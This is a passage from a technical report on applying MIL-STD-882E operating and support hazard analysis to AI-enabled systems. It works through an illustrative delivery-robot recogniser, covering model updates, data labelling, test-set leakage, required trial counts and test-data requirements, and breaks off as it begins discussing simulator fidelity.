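A joint test of the operator and the recogniser shows how well they perform that day. Afterwards, technicians clean the cameras, replace parts and load new software, and any of these jobs can make the robot more dangerous than it was when it passed. Contractors look for such hazards in the operating and support hazard analysis, Task 206 of MIL-STD-882E.

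### What Task 206 requires

Besides looking for new hazards, analysts performing Task 206 judge whether the planned procedures, facilities and equipment are adequate to control the hazards already on record. The Department of Defense expects this work to begin, typically, during engineering and manufacturing development, when a programme completes the detailed design and prepares for production. The analysts consider:

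- the planned configurations of the system and the facilities it connects to
- the environments in which people will operate and support it
- tools and other support equipment, which can include a training simulator
- the procedures, the order of the steps and the effects of doing two tasks at once
- human factors and any rules about who may do the work
- unplanned events, including those that begin with human error
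- past evaluations of similar systems and of the work that supported them

Two tasks that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose engineers have slowed the delivery robot to 1 m/s, which gives the operator 20 seconds to complete an abort that takes 14. The robot also sends pictures to its developers over the radio link that carries the abort command. If the transfer raises the link's delay from two seconds to nine, an abort takes 21 seconds, which is too late. An analyst who reviewed the two procedures one at a time would probably miss this hazard.

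For every activity that involves a known hazard, the analysts must record when it happens, roughly how often, how many people take part and what would reduce the risk. Frequency matters a great deal for AI because developers may replace a model many times. Suppose one model load in 200 goes wrong unnoticed. A robot that receives a new model every month for ten years goes through 120 loads, and the chance of at least one bad load is about 45 per cent. With one load a year, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, but the robot runs for longer with any faults that the next model would have fixed.

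The analysts must also identify any engineered safety devices needed and any design changes needed in the hardware, software, facilities or test equipment. They also specify protective equipment and its limitations, warnings, emergency procedures, training requirements, and rules for packing, storing, transporting and disposing of hazardous items. They examine how bought-in products affect the rest of the system. For an AI function, these products could include a commercial vision model on which the developers built their own recogniser.

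Another required output is a list of potentially hazardous modes under the operator's control, such as manual driving. The robots' screen also lets the operator change the required likelihood of success, and an operator in a hurry might lower it to finish a delivery. If a lower setting makes the recogniser accept weaker matches, that setting also belongs on the list, even though it looks like a preference rather than a control.

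The contractor's report describes the system and the methods, assumptions and data behind the analysis. It must include a complete list of the warnings, cautions and procedures needed for the manuals and training courses. The contractor updates the analysis "as necessary" after changes to the design or operations.

### The support work that AI adds

A mechanic replaces a worn seal to return a pump to its original condition, but a technician who loads a new model into a robot deliberately changes how it behaves. Support staff therefore take part in design, often without a designer's title or tools.

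Mutuel identifies seven areas of safety concern along the life cycle of an Army AI system. They include defining which data matter for safety, limiting how developers prune a model, keeping training and testing independent, and creating a closed loop that feeds experience in service back into risk management. The development concerns arise again each time a programme retrains the model of a system already in use.

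**Updating the model.** The developer trains a new version, the programme office approves it and a technician loads it. The new version can be better on average but worse in conditions that matter. Suppose the old recogniser makes 20 wrong deliveries per 100,000 in any weather, while the new one makes 5 in dry weather and 95 in rain. If it rains during one delivery in ten, the new one makes 14 wrong deliveries per 100,000 overall, which is 30 per cent fewer than the old one, even though its rate in rain is almost five times as high.

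Pruning can cause a similar problem. Developers remove parts of a network so that it will run on a smaller computer, and the parts that seem to contribute least may be the ones that handle rare cases. If they test the full network but load the pruned one, they have not tested the model that is in use.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs air traffic control in the United States. Its rule for software changes in general requires staff to use a process as rigorous as the one that produced the software, or to follow separate aviation guidance on software loaded in the field, selectable options, user-modifiable parts and data that adapt a system to its site. Under this rule, a file of network weights would need controls even though it contains no program instructions and could be mistaken for mere data. This is sensible, since the weights determine whom the robot selects.

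Data staff select pictures from the field, label them and discard the unusable ones. They may never see a robot, but their reasonable decisions can still create hazards on the street. For example, someone who deletes blurred pictures to improve the training set may delete most of the pictures taken in rain, so the next model is trained mainly on pictures of dry weather. Staff can also put the same pictures in the training and test sets, which makes the model appear better than it is.

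A recogniser can become less reliable when its inputs change, even if nobody has altered it. Heavy winter coats, for example, change the side profile that the robots' recogniser looks for. Mutuel would make the gaining command, the organisation that receives the equipment, responsible for monitoring the AI in service. That command sees the coats before the developer does, but it may not have staff who can tell a series of chance errors from a lasting decline.

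It also needs a trustworthy measure. The easiest to collect is how often operators overrule the recogniser, but this rate falls both when the recogniser improves and when operators stop checking. A command that relied on it alone could therefore mistake a growing hazard for an improvement. Staff could instead compare a random sample of deliveries with an independent record of who received each package.

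**Rolling back a faulty version.** If a new model performs badly, the quickest remedy is to restore the old one. The robot may then be less safe than it was before the update, and the maintainer may not realise this. For example, a technician may have recalibrated the camera for the new model, or operators may have got used to a screen that the old model does not fully support. The fault that led to the update also returns. A rollback therefore needs its own procedure and test, and the maintainers should rehearse it before they need it. They also have to decide what to do with robots that are out on deliveries when the order to roll back arrives.

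### A worksheet for the delivery robots

The Department specifies what the analysis must contain but not its layout. Analysts can build a worksheet from the outputs of Task 206 and the fields of the hazard tracking system, which keeps a running record of each hazard. Those fields include the software release, the system mode, the causal factor, the mishap, the initial and target risk codes, the safety measures, the method of verification and the person responsible. The FAA's worksheet for operational safety assessments adds two helpful columns, one for the system state in which the hazard is worst and one for the reasons each existing control should work.

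The worksheet below combines some of these fields to fit on a page. The robots, staffing and risk codes are illustrative, and a real programme would have to justify each probability level.

| Activity, people and frequency | Worst system state | Hazard and cause | Initial risk | Measures | Target risk | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load a new recognition model: one technician, monthly | The robot is about to leave the depot | The robot is ready to deliver with a model that does not match its camera settings, because the technician loaded the wrong file | Wrong delivery, 1C (High) | The robot will not start unless the model and settings form a tested set; the screen shows the version | 1D (Serious) | Try to start the robot with damaged, outdated and mismatched files |
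| Recalibrate a camera: one technician, every three months and after repairs | Two people stand close together in the picture | The colour and infrared pictures do not line up, so the recogniser combines two people's features; the technician put the calibration plate at the wrong distance | Wrong delivery, 1C (High) | A fixed frame holds the plate at the right distance; the robot checks its alignment before each trip | 1D (Serious) | Have someone who did not write the procedure follow it; misalign the camera deliberately |
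| Take manual control in rain: one operator, twice a week | The robot is moving among pedestrians with water on its lens | The robot is moving towards a pedestrian whom the operator sees too late, because of the wet lens and the radio delay | Collision with permanent partial disability, 2C (Serious) | Manual mode limits speed to 0.5 m/s and keeps a separate collision sensor active | 2D (Medium) | Drive a wet test course with dummy pedestrians |
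| Return field images for retraining: two data staff, weekly | The next model is in training | The new model will accept lookalikes, because staff used the recogniser's own matches as labels, including the wrong ones | Wrong delivery, 1C (High) | Take labels from an independent delivery record; keep the test images separate | 1D (Serious) | Insert pictures with known wrong labels and count how many the checks catch |

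A complete entry would also include the software release it applies to. Without that, a maintainer could not tell whether a measure that worked for one model has been tested with the next.

The first row relies on an engineered feature. An instruction to check the file name would be cheaper, but it would depend on a technician who does the same job every month for a hundred robots. That fleet would need 12,000 loads over ten years. If one load in 200 were bad, there would be about 60 bad loads, and even a careful technician would find it hard to stay alert to such a rare error.

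In the second row, the technician works on the camera and the harm reaches a stranger days later. The same job needs a separate row for the technician's own safety, because the camera needs power for calibration and the robot's arms may share the supply. OSHA's *Anticipate Hazards Associated with Nonroutine Situations*, from the US workplace safety regulator, gives a similar example in which a maintenance worker disconnects equipment that has more than one energy source, the machinery moves unexpectedly, and the worker risks being crushed or electrocuted. SLAC's *Hazard Analysis Procedure* (2026) requires staff at the American accelerator laboratory to determine before service work whether any energy source could harm them. If one could, they must control it with a lockout procedure, which physically prevents anyone from restoring the power. Engineers could make lockout easier on the robots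 by giving the arms a separate switch that a technician can lock.

The third row depends on a delay that operators may not notice. With a round-trip delay of two seconds, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels three metres between capturing a pedestrian on camera and receiving the operator's command, even if the operator reacts instantly. At 0.5 m/s it travels one metre. Giving control back creates another hazard, since the recogniser might select the nearest person as soon as it resumes. That hazard needs its own row and a requirement that the robot keep the package locked until it completes a new check.

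The fourth row is the hardest to verify because months may pass between a labelling mistake and its effect. A wrong label can cause harm only after the developers train a model on it, a technician loads that model and the robot encounters a similar face or figure. By then the data staff may have mislabelled thousands more pictures in the same way.

The three wrong-delivery rows all have targets of Serious or higher. A Medium target would require the probability to fall to level E, and a few trials of a loading or labelling procedure could not demonstrate that.

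### Air traffic control and other industries

The FAA's analysis has the same name and much of the same content. A system developer usually performs it, and the agency's programme managers must approve it before the system enters service. It covers normal use, training, testing, installation, repair, storage, disposal, emergency escape and the response to an accident.

The FAA gives more detail than the Department on how to examine a procedure. Analysts check every step, however simple, for possible errors and for other things a person might do instead. They assume that people may take shortcuts when a procedure is long, tiring, uncomfortable or unclear. They ask whether the deadlines for safety-critical tasks are realistic and whether someone can reach the emergency stop. Checking the deadlines for the robots would have shown that the operator needs 14 seconds but has only 13.3.

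Testers who did not write the procedures then try them out, using a checklist. They follow each procedure as written and also try to anticipate what users might do differently. Using separate testers is particularly valuable for AI support work. For example, an engineer who knows which model file to load may not notice that the instructions leave a depot technician to choose between two files with nearly identical names.

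The FAA directs its analysts to focus on the safety of air traffic rather than the safety of operators and maintainers. In the camera example, an FAA analyst would concentrate on the misaligned pictures and consider the injury to the technician's hand mainly if it could affect traffic. The Department's task covers both hazards. A programme that uses the FAA's checklist therefore has to add the hazards that its own workers face.

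The Air Traffic Organization's *Operating and Support Hazard Analysis* specifies the report that a contractor must deliver to the organization, which is the FAA's operating arm. The contractor evaluates how well procedures control hazards, makes sure that the procedures do not introduce new ones, and uses the results to identify new requirements and verify existing ones.

Other fields divide the work differently. ECSS (2008), the European body for space standards, uses the name "operating hazard analysis". Employers in general industry often use a job hazard analysis, in which they split a job into tasks and list the hazards and possible injuries for each. This method is better suited to the risk to the technician's hand than to the risk from the mislabelled picture, because it focuses on the person doing the job.

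Chemical plants include human error in their process hazard analyses (PHAs), which examine how a plant could release something toxic, flammable or explosive. American regulators expect these analyses to cover "human factors", but the regulations do not define the term. *Addressing Human Factors During PHAs* therefore looks for its meaning in citations, settlement agreements and compliance directives. Its strategy relies on techniques that plants already use: checklists, what-if questions, failure modes and effects analysis, and hazard and operability analysis, in which a team examines deviations from the intended operation. A plant could use any of these to examine an AI adviser in its control room, though an ordinary checklist would not cover who labels the training data.

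Medical device manufacturers usually speak of use-related risk analysis, which covers what can go wrong when patients and clinicians handle a device. Hospitals can analyse their own procedures with healthcare failure mode and effect analysis. *Decoding the Worksheet* (2003) explains the form used in this method. The team first evaluates each failure to decide whether it needs to look for the causes. The form has columns for whether the failure is a single-point weakness, whether a control already exists and how detectable the failure is. The team then chooses to control, accept or eliminate the problem, names a person responsible and records whether management agrees.

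The detectability column would improve the robots' worksheet, where a damaged model file and a set of wrong labels have the same risk code. A technician can discover the damaged file in seconds, but the wrong labels can pass unnoticed through training, testing and loading.

### Late analysis, changing models and reliance on procedures

Critics can object that Task 206 comes too late to influence the design. The FAA's version comes even later, when the developer knows the details of the design and some remedies have become expensive. For example, giving the robots a separate radio channel for aborts costs little during design, but adding one to a hundred finished robots means taking each of them apart.

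The Department says only that the analysis "typically" begins in that phase, so engineers can start earlier. They know before the robot is finished that someone will load models, clean lenses and return pictures. They can list these activities during the preliminary hazard analysis and ask what each will require of the design. But they cannot test whether a technician will put the calibration plate in the right place until the plate and the instructions exist. A sensible programme would do the analysis twice, first with a list of activities and later with real procedures and people, because the first pass takes much less work than reopening the design.

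A harder objection is that the analysis assumes a fixed system. The Department answers this in part by requiring updates after design or operational changes. However, it specifies for the subsystem and system hazard analyses that design changes include software changes, and does not specify this in Task 206. A contractor could argue that new weights in an unchanged network are neither a design change nor an operational one. The programme office can prevent that argument by stating in the contract that every new model counts as a design change.

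JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), from the armed services' joint software safety authorities, recommends that contracts include Task 206. During the system's life, engineers should assess every proposed change and its effects on operations, look for new hazards and causes arising from changes and use, and then update all the safety documents. JS-SSA also wants the buyer's safety staff to have a vote on the boards that approve changes.

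Winter coats would still cause trouble. The robots and their procedures stay the same and no one submits a change proposal, so no change board meets. The update rule works only if someone is monitoring the inputs and has the authority to reopen the analysis. A programme could set the trigger in advance, such as a certain number of wrong matches in a random sample or the first deployment in snow.

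Frequent updates create the opposite problem. If developers release a model every month, a full analysis each time may be impractical, and staff may start copying last month's worksheet. The programme could analyse the update procedure thoroughly once and define limits within which a new model needs only a set of tests. The limits might be the same camera, the same kind of street and an error rate no higher than the current model's in each type of weather. The recogniser that causes 95 wrong deliveries per 100,000 in rain would fall outside these limits, despite its better average, and would need a full analysis.

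The last objection is that analysts who study procedures will tend to recommend more procedures, which rank near the bottom of the order of precedence. Task 206 reduces this risk somewhat by requiring analysts to identify design changes and engineered devices as well as warnings and training. But the Department demands a complete list only of the warnings, cautions and procedures, a requirement that a contractor can meet with a long manual. The FAA's guidance encourages this tendency by stating that the analysis "does not uncover design problems" in hardware or software. Yet the same guidance lists design flaws among the causes that analysts should identify, and hardware and software changes among the recommendations they may make.

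Most of the measures in the robots' worksheet are design changes that analysts found by studying procedures: the start-up check, the frame for the plate and the speed limit. The objection therefore applies more to doing the analysis late than to the method itself. Once the budget for design changes has run out, a warning label is often the only measure left.

### Assessing equipment and operational risk together

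The Army currently separates the risk of equipment from the risk of using it. Before soldiers receive a system, it must be certified as safe when they operate it as intended and in the intended environment. That assessment covers the risks of design, installation, operation, maintenance and environment. Once soldiers have the system, commanders use a separate process to manage the risks of their own operations and decide which risks to accept.

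Mutuel argues that current safety requirements are probably not suited to AI and proposes moving towards "composite risk", which would combine the two assessments. The two recognisers illustrate the case for this. The developer assessed the new model for a city where it rains on one delivery in ten, and found that it made 14 wrong deliveries per 100,000, against the old model's 20. If a unit takes the robots to a port where it rains on six deliveries in ten, the new model makes 59 wrong deliveries per 100,000, while the old one still makes 20. This happens without anyone breaking the robot or disobeying the manual. The unit would be safer with the old model, but would update if it relied on the equipment assessment alone.

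In a combined assessment, the same people would see both the weather at the port and the error rates in rain. Mutuel's plan also includes analysing several connected systems together, because the system boundary is no longer obvious when one controller directs several robots. Analysts would have to decide whether the system is one robot, all the robots or the whole unit with its operators and maintainers.

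The proposal has practical difficulties, some of which Mutuel acknowledges. The Army is losing institutional knowledge while it tries to buy off-the-shelf products faster and release software continuously. Guidance and requirements for fielding AI are missing. The command receiving a system would have to monitor it, and to do so would need the developer's error rates by condition, access to the robots' records and people who can interpret both. Mutuel gives no formula for combining the two kinds of risk.

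Combining them could also weaken the pressure to fix the equipment. A programme might present a recogniser that performs badly in rain as acceptable because the unit has agreed not to use it in rain. The combined risk would look low, but it would depend on an instruction that a commander may override to make an urgent delivery in a storm. Analysts can limit this danger by recording the risk both with and without the restriction, so readers can see how much of the safety depends on people following it.

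## What the analyses require of test data

A combined assessment needs error rates for each kind of weather, which requires testing the recogniser in each kind. The other hazards in the analyses also require tests in the situations they describe, most of which testers can recreate. Developers who collect test data without a list of these situations will tend to gather what is easy to photograph, such as one person on a clear day.

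### From hazards to test conditions

Testers turn a hazard into a test condition by specifying the circumstances that make it dangerous, what the people and the machine should do, and which result counts as a failure. For example, the late abort becomes a trial in which the recogniser takes over at a distance of 20 m from a stranger. The trial fails if the robot releases the package before the abort takes effect. The worksheet row on camera calibration becomes a set of trials with deliberately misaligned colour and infrared images.

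Testers then count the cases they have for each condition. The numbers below are illustrative. "Ordinary staff" means the operators, technicians and data staff who will do the job in service. A dash marks a condition that stored pictures cannot test.

| Test condition | Source in the analyses | Stored pictures | Trials by developers | Trials by ordinary staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recogniser selects a lookalike | Missing abort | 400 | 40 | 0 |
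| Both robots select someone at once | Abort of a correct delivery | – | 12 | 0 |
| The recogniser takes over 20 m from a stranger | Late abort | – | 30 | 6 |
| The operator aborts and the stranger stays in view | Abort that ends too soon | – | 10 | 4 |
| The model does not match the camera settings | Loading a model | 500 | 5 | 0 |
| Colour and infrared pictures do not line up, with two people close together | Recalibrating a camera | 0 | 0 | 0 |
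| The operator drives in rain with water on the lens | Taking manual control | – | 8 | 0 |
| The retraining pictures include known wrong labels | Returning field images | 200 | 3 | 0 |

The calibration row is empty, so the programme has no evidence about that hazard. The last column is also nearly empty, because developers ran 108 of the 118 trials.

Some combinations of conditions can still be missing from the test data without the table showing it. Suppose the 400 lookalike pictures come from a set of 20,000, a tenth of which show rain. If rain and lookalikes are unrelated, only about 40 pictures show both. Testers cannot give every combination its own row, because ten conditions that are each present or absent make 1,024 combinations. The hazard analysis gives them a reason to choose lookalikes in rain over a combination that it does not link to a hazard.

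The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a similar approach called scenario-driven development. Engineers divide the operating domain, meaning the range of conditions the system should handle, into a catalogue of scenarios. For each scenario and each learned component, they specify how much data they need and how it must vary. They set stricter error targets for scenarios that could cause severe harm. A separate verification team writes its own data requirements and collects its own data. The National Academies also suggest having several teams write requirements independently and treating agreement between them as a sign that the requirements are valid. Agreement is a weaker sign if the teams have similar experience, since they may all forget the same scenario.

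### Matching the conditions of use

Suppose the recogniser errs on 1 per cent of pictures taken in clear weather and 8 per cent of those taken in rain. On a test set where 10 per cent of the pictures were taken in rain, its error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%. In a city where it rains during 40 per cent of deliveries, the rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 8% = 3.8%.

Testers can redo this sum for any city if they recorded the weather for each picture, but not if they kept only the overall error rate of 1.7 per cent. The test set does not need the same mix of weather as the field if testers reweight the results, and it is often better to collect extra pictures of the rarer condition. A set of 1,000 pictures with 10 per cent rain contains only 100 rain pictures, and eight errors among 100 are consistent with a true error rate of about 3.5 to 15 per cent. Even if the clear-weather rate is exact,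 the error rate in the rainy city could then be anything from 2 to nearly 7 per cent.

Reweighting works only if the rain in the test resembles the rain in the field. Even a thousand test pictures taken in drizzle are of little use for predicting how the system will perform in a storm. The National Academies give a medical example. Developers often train an imaging system on patients at a university hospital, and it then performs worse at a hospital that treats mainly military veterans or people from rural areas.

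### Correct labels

Testers score a recogniser against labels that people have assigned. If one label in 100 is wrong, a perfect recogniser will appear to make mistakes 1 per cent of the time, and the test cannot establish that any other recogniser errs less often than that. Missing labels hide mistakes, because the test does not count an error when a detector overlooks a pedestrian whom nobody has marked in the picture.

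Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four widely used image datasets, two of which, KITTI and Cityscapes, show street scenes. Annotators drew a box around every object that might belong to a class, and at least 11 people then judged what each box contained. The number of labelled objects in KITTI rose by 60 per cent, from 39,597 to 63,348. Experts who checked 600 KITTI images found that the original labels had missed 41.5 per cent of the visible objects and the new ones 11.6 per cent. For Cityscapes, the figures were 11.1 and 3.8 per cent.

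The KITTI figure looks worse than it is because it includes regions that the original annotators deliberately left out of scoring. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was at least 80 per cent certain, the number of missing labels fell from 22,710 to 961, or 2.4 per cent of the original total. But small objects in street images are often distant people, and a robot that needs 14 seconds' warning has to detect people while they are far away.

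Detectors' scores changed with the new labels, but their ranking stayed largely the same. Flawed labels may therefore be good enough for choosing the better of two recognisers, but they are a poor basis for claiming that its error rate is low enough to be safe.

### Independence from the training data

A drone on a real rescue would meet people who were not in its training data, and a test shows how a recogniser handles such people only if the people in the test pictures are also new to it. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (Varga, 2026) examines a system that lets people signal to a rescue drone with ten gestures. Its developers had reported more than 99 per cent accuracy. They had filmed six people, then randomly assigned 90 per cent of the data to training and 10 per cent to testing. If each person contributed equally, one person's data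 would make up about 17 per cent of the total, which is more than the whole test set, so everyone in the test set must also have been in the training set.

Varga worked from the published results and did not retrain the system with all data from some people kept aside for testing. The analysis therefore undermines the 99 per cent figure but does not provide a correct one. Varga also showed the learning curves to three AI chatbots, and their responses all suggested leakage, which means that test information reached the training process. The chatbots' agreement is much weaker evidence than the arithmetic of the split.

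Medical AI has the same problem. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* discusses a dataset of blood-cell images used to detect leukaemia.

Splitting cell images at random puts cells from the same patient in both the training and test sets, so a model can learn to recognise how that patient's sample was stained. Early entrants in a 2019 challenge on one collection of such images had modest scores, while later studies that split the same collection by image reported nearly perfect ones. This leakage between the sets may explain part of the difference, according to the *Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark* (2026).

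Such splits are common. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026), which covers household and medical waste, reviewed 30 earlier studies. Twenty had split their pictures without grouping them, nine did not describe the split, and one had added pictures from a different day. None kept all the pictures of a physical object on the same side of the split. In surgery, *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) could confirm that the test set was untouched in only 46.5 per cent of 43 cases. In another 37.2 per cent, it was unclear whether the test set was untouched.

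The size of the effect is harder to establish than its frequency. Removing leaked items often changes the training set too, so a lower score may reflect less varied training data. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025), a study of fault detection in machine bearings, avoids this by keeping the trained model fixed and changing only the test set. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compares leaky and clean procedures on 2,047 data sets and argues that developers should worry about some types of leakage far more than others.

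Reusing a test set can also make it unreliable, because developers keep the changes that raise their score on it. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* cites an experiment that built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard picture collection, by following the original procedure. Every model's accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The paper attributes the drop to years of reuse, though slightly harder pictures in the new set could also have caused it.

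The remedy depends on what the developers want to claim. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends keeping all data from some people, devices or sites out of training and using them for testing. For the robots, a claim about new recipients requires testing on people who don't appear in the training data, and a claim about new cities requires testing on a city that contributed no training pictures. Testers can also check whether a model relies on shortcuts. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) measures how well a model can classify brain scans from the file headers alone. For the robots, testers could similarly cut the people out of the pictures and see whether the recogniser still finds its "recipient" from the background.

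### Rare cases and the number of trials

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of safety. If trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

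A perfect score on the 40 pictures of lookalikes in rain is therefore compatible with an error rate of about 7 per cent. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. A hundred robots making 10,000 deliveries each would complete only a million deliveries over their lifetimes. If the one-in-a-million limit applies to a robot's lifetime instead of a single delivery, the requirement grows to 30 billion trials.

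The formula requires three million separate encounters with different people. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces three million pictures in about 28 hours, but consecutive pictures are almost identical, so a recogniser that gets one right will probably get the next one right too.

An independent safeguard reduces the testing burden much more than extra pictures do. Suppose a wrong delivery happens only if the recogniser chooses wrongly and the passcode lock also fails. If each failure occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 deliveries, and the two are independent, fewer than one delivery in a million will be wrong. About 3,000 trials without a failure would support each figure, though the confidence that both are correct is only about 90 per cent. Testers must also justify assuming independence, for example by checking that a match reported by the recogniser does not open the lock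 by itself.

### Nagy's tables of missing and sparse data

A recogniser can also fail because part of its input is absent. *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022) proposes that contractors deliver an AI Development Plan, which includes tables for this problem. Nagy distinguishes missing data, where the collecting equipment has failed (e.g. a broken radar), from sparse data, where the equipment works but has nothing to detect (e.g. a radar pointed at an empty sky).

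The developer first ranks the attributes, or pieces of input, by their importance to each class the algorithm must recognise. Primary attributes matter most, and secondary and tertiary ones help when the primary ones are unavailable. The tables have four sections:

1. The number of data sources available for a decision, and the number of primary, secondary and tertiary attributes they supply.
2. The percentage of training examples that contain each group of attributes.
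3. The success rate required with each group or mixture of groups.
4. The number of examples of each class, to show whether some classes have far more than others.

The buyer sets the required figures and a tolerance, and the developer fills in a matching table of actual figures. Nagy illustrates the format with a robot delivery project that has five classes and 17 attributes, but uses letters instead of numbers. The figures below, for the robots' recogniser, are invented and combine the second and third sections.

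| Input available | Required share | Actual share | Required success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and infrared | 70% ± 5 | 88% | 99% | 99.2% |
| Colour only, infrared camera failed | 15% ± 3 | 2% | 97% | 81% |
| Colour, with infrared working but showing little | 15% ± 3 | 10% | 97% | 95% |

The overall success rate is 98.4 per cent if the test set has the actual mix and 95.8 per cent if it has the required mix. The table shows both the shortage of examples with a failed camera and the poor performance on them, neither of which is visible in the overall figure.

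Nagy adds two measures of the training set. The Training Set Alignment Test compares the required ranking of attributes with how often they occur and gives a score out of ten; the worked example scores 8.3. StAR-n plots the proportions of primary attributes and of examples containing them on a chart with green, yellow and red zones. If the result falls in the red zone, the developer must explain how someone will supervise the algorithm when something unexpected happens.

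These measures count what is in the data but do not show whether it is correct, so a training set full of mislabelled pictures could score well. The fourth section also sets a target of equal numbers in each class. This helps the algorithm learn the rarer classes, but it does not reflect how often each class occurs in the field or how dangerous a mistake would be.

Nagy recommends selecting the test data at random and setting them aside before any developer sees them. If real data are scarce, the programme should consider keeping all of them for testing and having the developers train on synthetic data.

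### Hazard analysis of the data set

Nagy's tables show whether the data meet the requirements, but someone still has to decide which requirements matter for safety. In *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Journal of System Safety, 2023), Glenn Carter, Alexander Chan, Chris Vinegar and Jason Rupert propose doing this by applying failure modes and effects analysis to the data set itself. Analysts would take each feature, source and kind of sample, ask how it could be wrong or absent, and trace the effect on the model and then on the system. The US Army's Aviation and Missile Center funded the work.

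For the robots, one entry might be infrared pictures of people in winter coats. If the training set has none, the recogniser may accept a stranger in a coat, and if the test set has none either, testing would not reveal the error. Another entry might be pictures of parked cars without people, but leaving these pictures out would probably matter much less.

Carter and colleagues point to CV-HAZOP as a model, a computer vision catalogue whose 1,469 entries link faults in a picture or scene to their consequences and risks. They want analysts to do this kind of analysis before anyone collects data, so that the programme spends its money on the cases that matter for safety. Developers could fill a remaining gap with synthetic data or add a requirement elsewhere in the system. They would report any gap they could not fill to the certifying authority.

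Contractors have since described similar processes. In *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems* (2024), Devoid and Middendorf describe the method used by their company, A-P-T Research. Its analysts examine the data, the operating domain, the model and how the AI fits into the larger system, then add the hazards they find to the programme's ordinary safety records. Devoid and Middendorf warn that even a slight change in the operating domain can greatly change a component's success rate. They give no results from a particular programme, so their paper shows that a contractor has adopted this approach, but not how many hazards it identifies.

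### The Pentagon's 2025 testing guidebook

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) advises government teams that test systems during development. It divides the checks on data into verification and validation. In verification, testers check whether the data are correct, properly labelled, sufficient, and free of deliberate tampering and unwanted bias. In validation, they check whether the data cover the whole mission, are statistically representative of real inputs, and include labels for everything that matters to the mission. They also check whether any synthetic data are equivalent to real data.

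The Department recommends a "data card" for each data set, recording its source, original purpose, date, processing and known limitations. According to the Department, it is common practice to set aside 10 to 30 per cent of the data for testing. Developers may use part of this, while outside testers keep one or more independent sets. Department policy requires official approval of data for a specific use, but when the guidebook appeared, the Department had not issued instructions for getting machine-learning data approved.

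Testers should also check what the developers are trying to maximise. In the guidebook's example, a contractor is rewarded when its chemical detector catches every attack. The contractor therefore puts avoiding missed attacks above almost everything else in training, and the detector raises so many false alarms that soldiers cannot use it. A contractor paid for each delivery its robot completes would have the opposite incentive, to accept weak matches. Developers easily overlook such questions. In surgical AI, *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* found that clinical needs had clearly influenced the choice of metric in only 6.5 per cent of 46 cases.

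The Department of Defense wants separate tests of average and worst-case performance. Engineers know to test an aircraft more closely near the speed of sound, where its behaviour changes abruptly. No comparable theory predicts where a neural network will fail, and its failures may be scattered among conditions it usually handles well. Testers therefore need more closely spaced test points and deliberate searches for failures.

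The operator response time used in a safety claim should come from tests with ordinary operators. Developers know which pictures confuse the recogniser and may abort sooner than an operator who has never seen it fail. The Department recommends assessing the quality of training on "representative warfighters", and warns against using engineers, contractors or handpicked "golden" crews. Trials with developers are still useful for finding faults in the equipment.

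### What good test data cannot show

Even an excellent test set covers only conditions somebody thought to include. Nagy accepts that no training set can prepare an algorithm for every surprise. The National Academies describe a similar limit for novelty detectors, which warn when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Engineers can test a detector on unfamiliar objects they have collected, but they cannot check before deployment whether those objects resemble those it will encounter in operation. Monitoring in service can reveal some of these failures, but only after people have been exposed to them.

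Engineers can respond by narrowing the operating limits. Suppose the robots stop delivering in rain in the city where it rains on 40 per cent of deliveries, and a sensor detects 95 per cent of those rainy deliveries. Out of every 100 planned deliveries, the robots make 60 in clear weather and two in undetected rain. They make 38 fewer deliveries, and their error rate falls from 3.8 to about 1.2 per cent, which is still far from one in a million. The improvement also depends on the sensor, and the National Academies caution that a detector built with machine learning will also make mistakes.

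In stress testing, testers look for failures directly. In the sequential searches that the Department of Defense recommends, the result of each test determines the next. If the recogniser gives a low-confidence result for a stranger in a dark coat, testers try darker coats, then dark coats in rain. They may find a failure in an afternoon that random trials would take months to find. However, they cannot use the results to estimate the failure rate in the field, because they deliberately chose difficult cases. If they find no failures, they may have tested the wrong cases.

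Formal methods prove mathematically that a system has a stated property, even for inputs that nobody has tested. The guidebook cites a 2018 tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, far smaller than many current networks. To prove that the recogniser selects only the recipient, engineers would also need a mathematical definition of the recipient's appearance in every possible picture, and they used machine learning because they had no such definition.

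Engineers can more easily prove properties of the conventional parts around the network. For the robots, it would be useful to prove that the package lock never opens unless the operator has consented and someone has entered the correct passcode. The proof would hold however badly the recogniser performed, as long as the hardware worked as the engineers assumed. The package could still go to the wrong person if the recipient had given someone else the passcode.

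## How faithful a simulator has to be

Testers cannot send robots with dangerous packages towards strangers to find out how often the operator stops the robots in time. They can run this test in a simulator, where they can also repeat a rare event hundreds of times. But every simulator leaves something out, and an omission that is harmless for one use can make the simulator worthless for another.

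### Three jobs and three kinds of fidelity

A programme may use a simulator to produce pictures for training and testing the recogniser, to test how the operator and the recogniser perform together, or to train operators. The simulator can produce pictures overnight with nobody at the controls, but for the other two uses it must respond to a person in real time.

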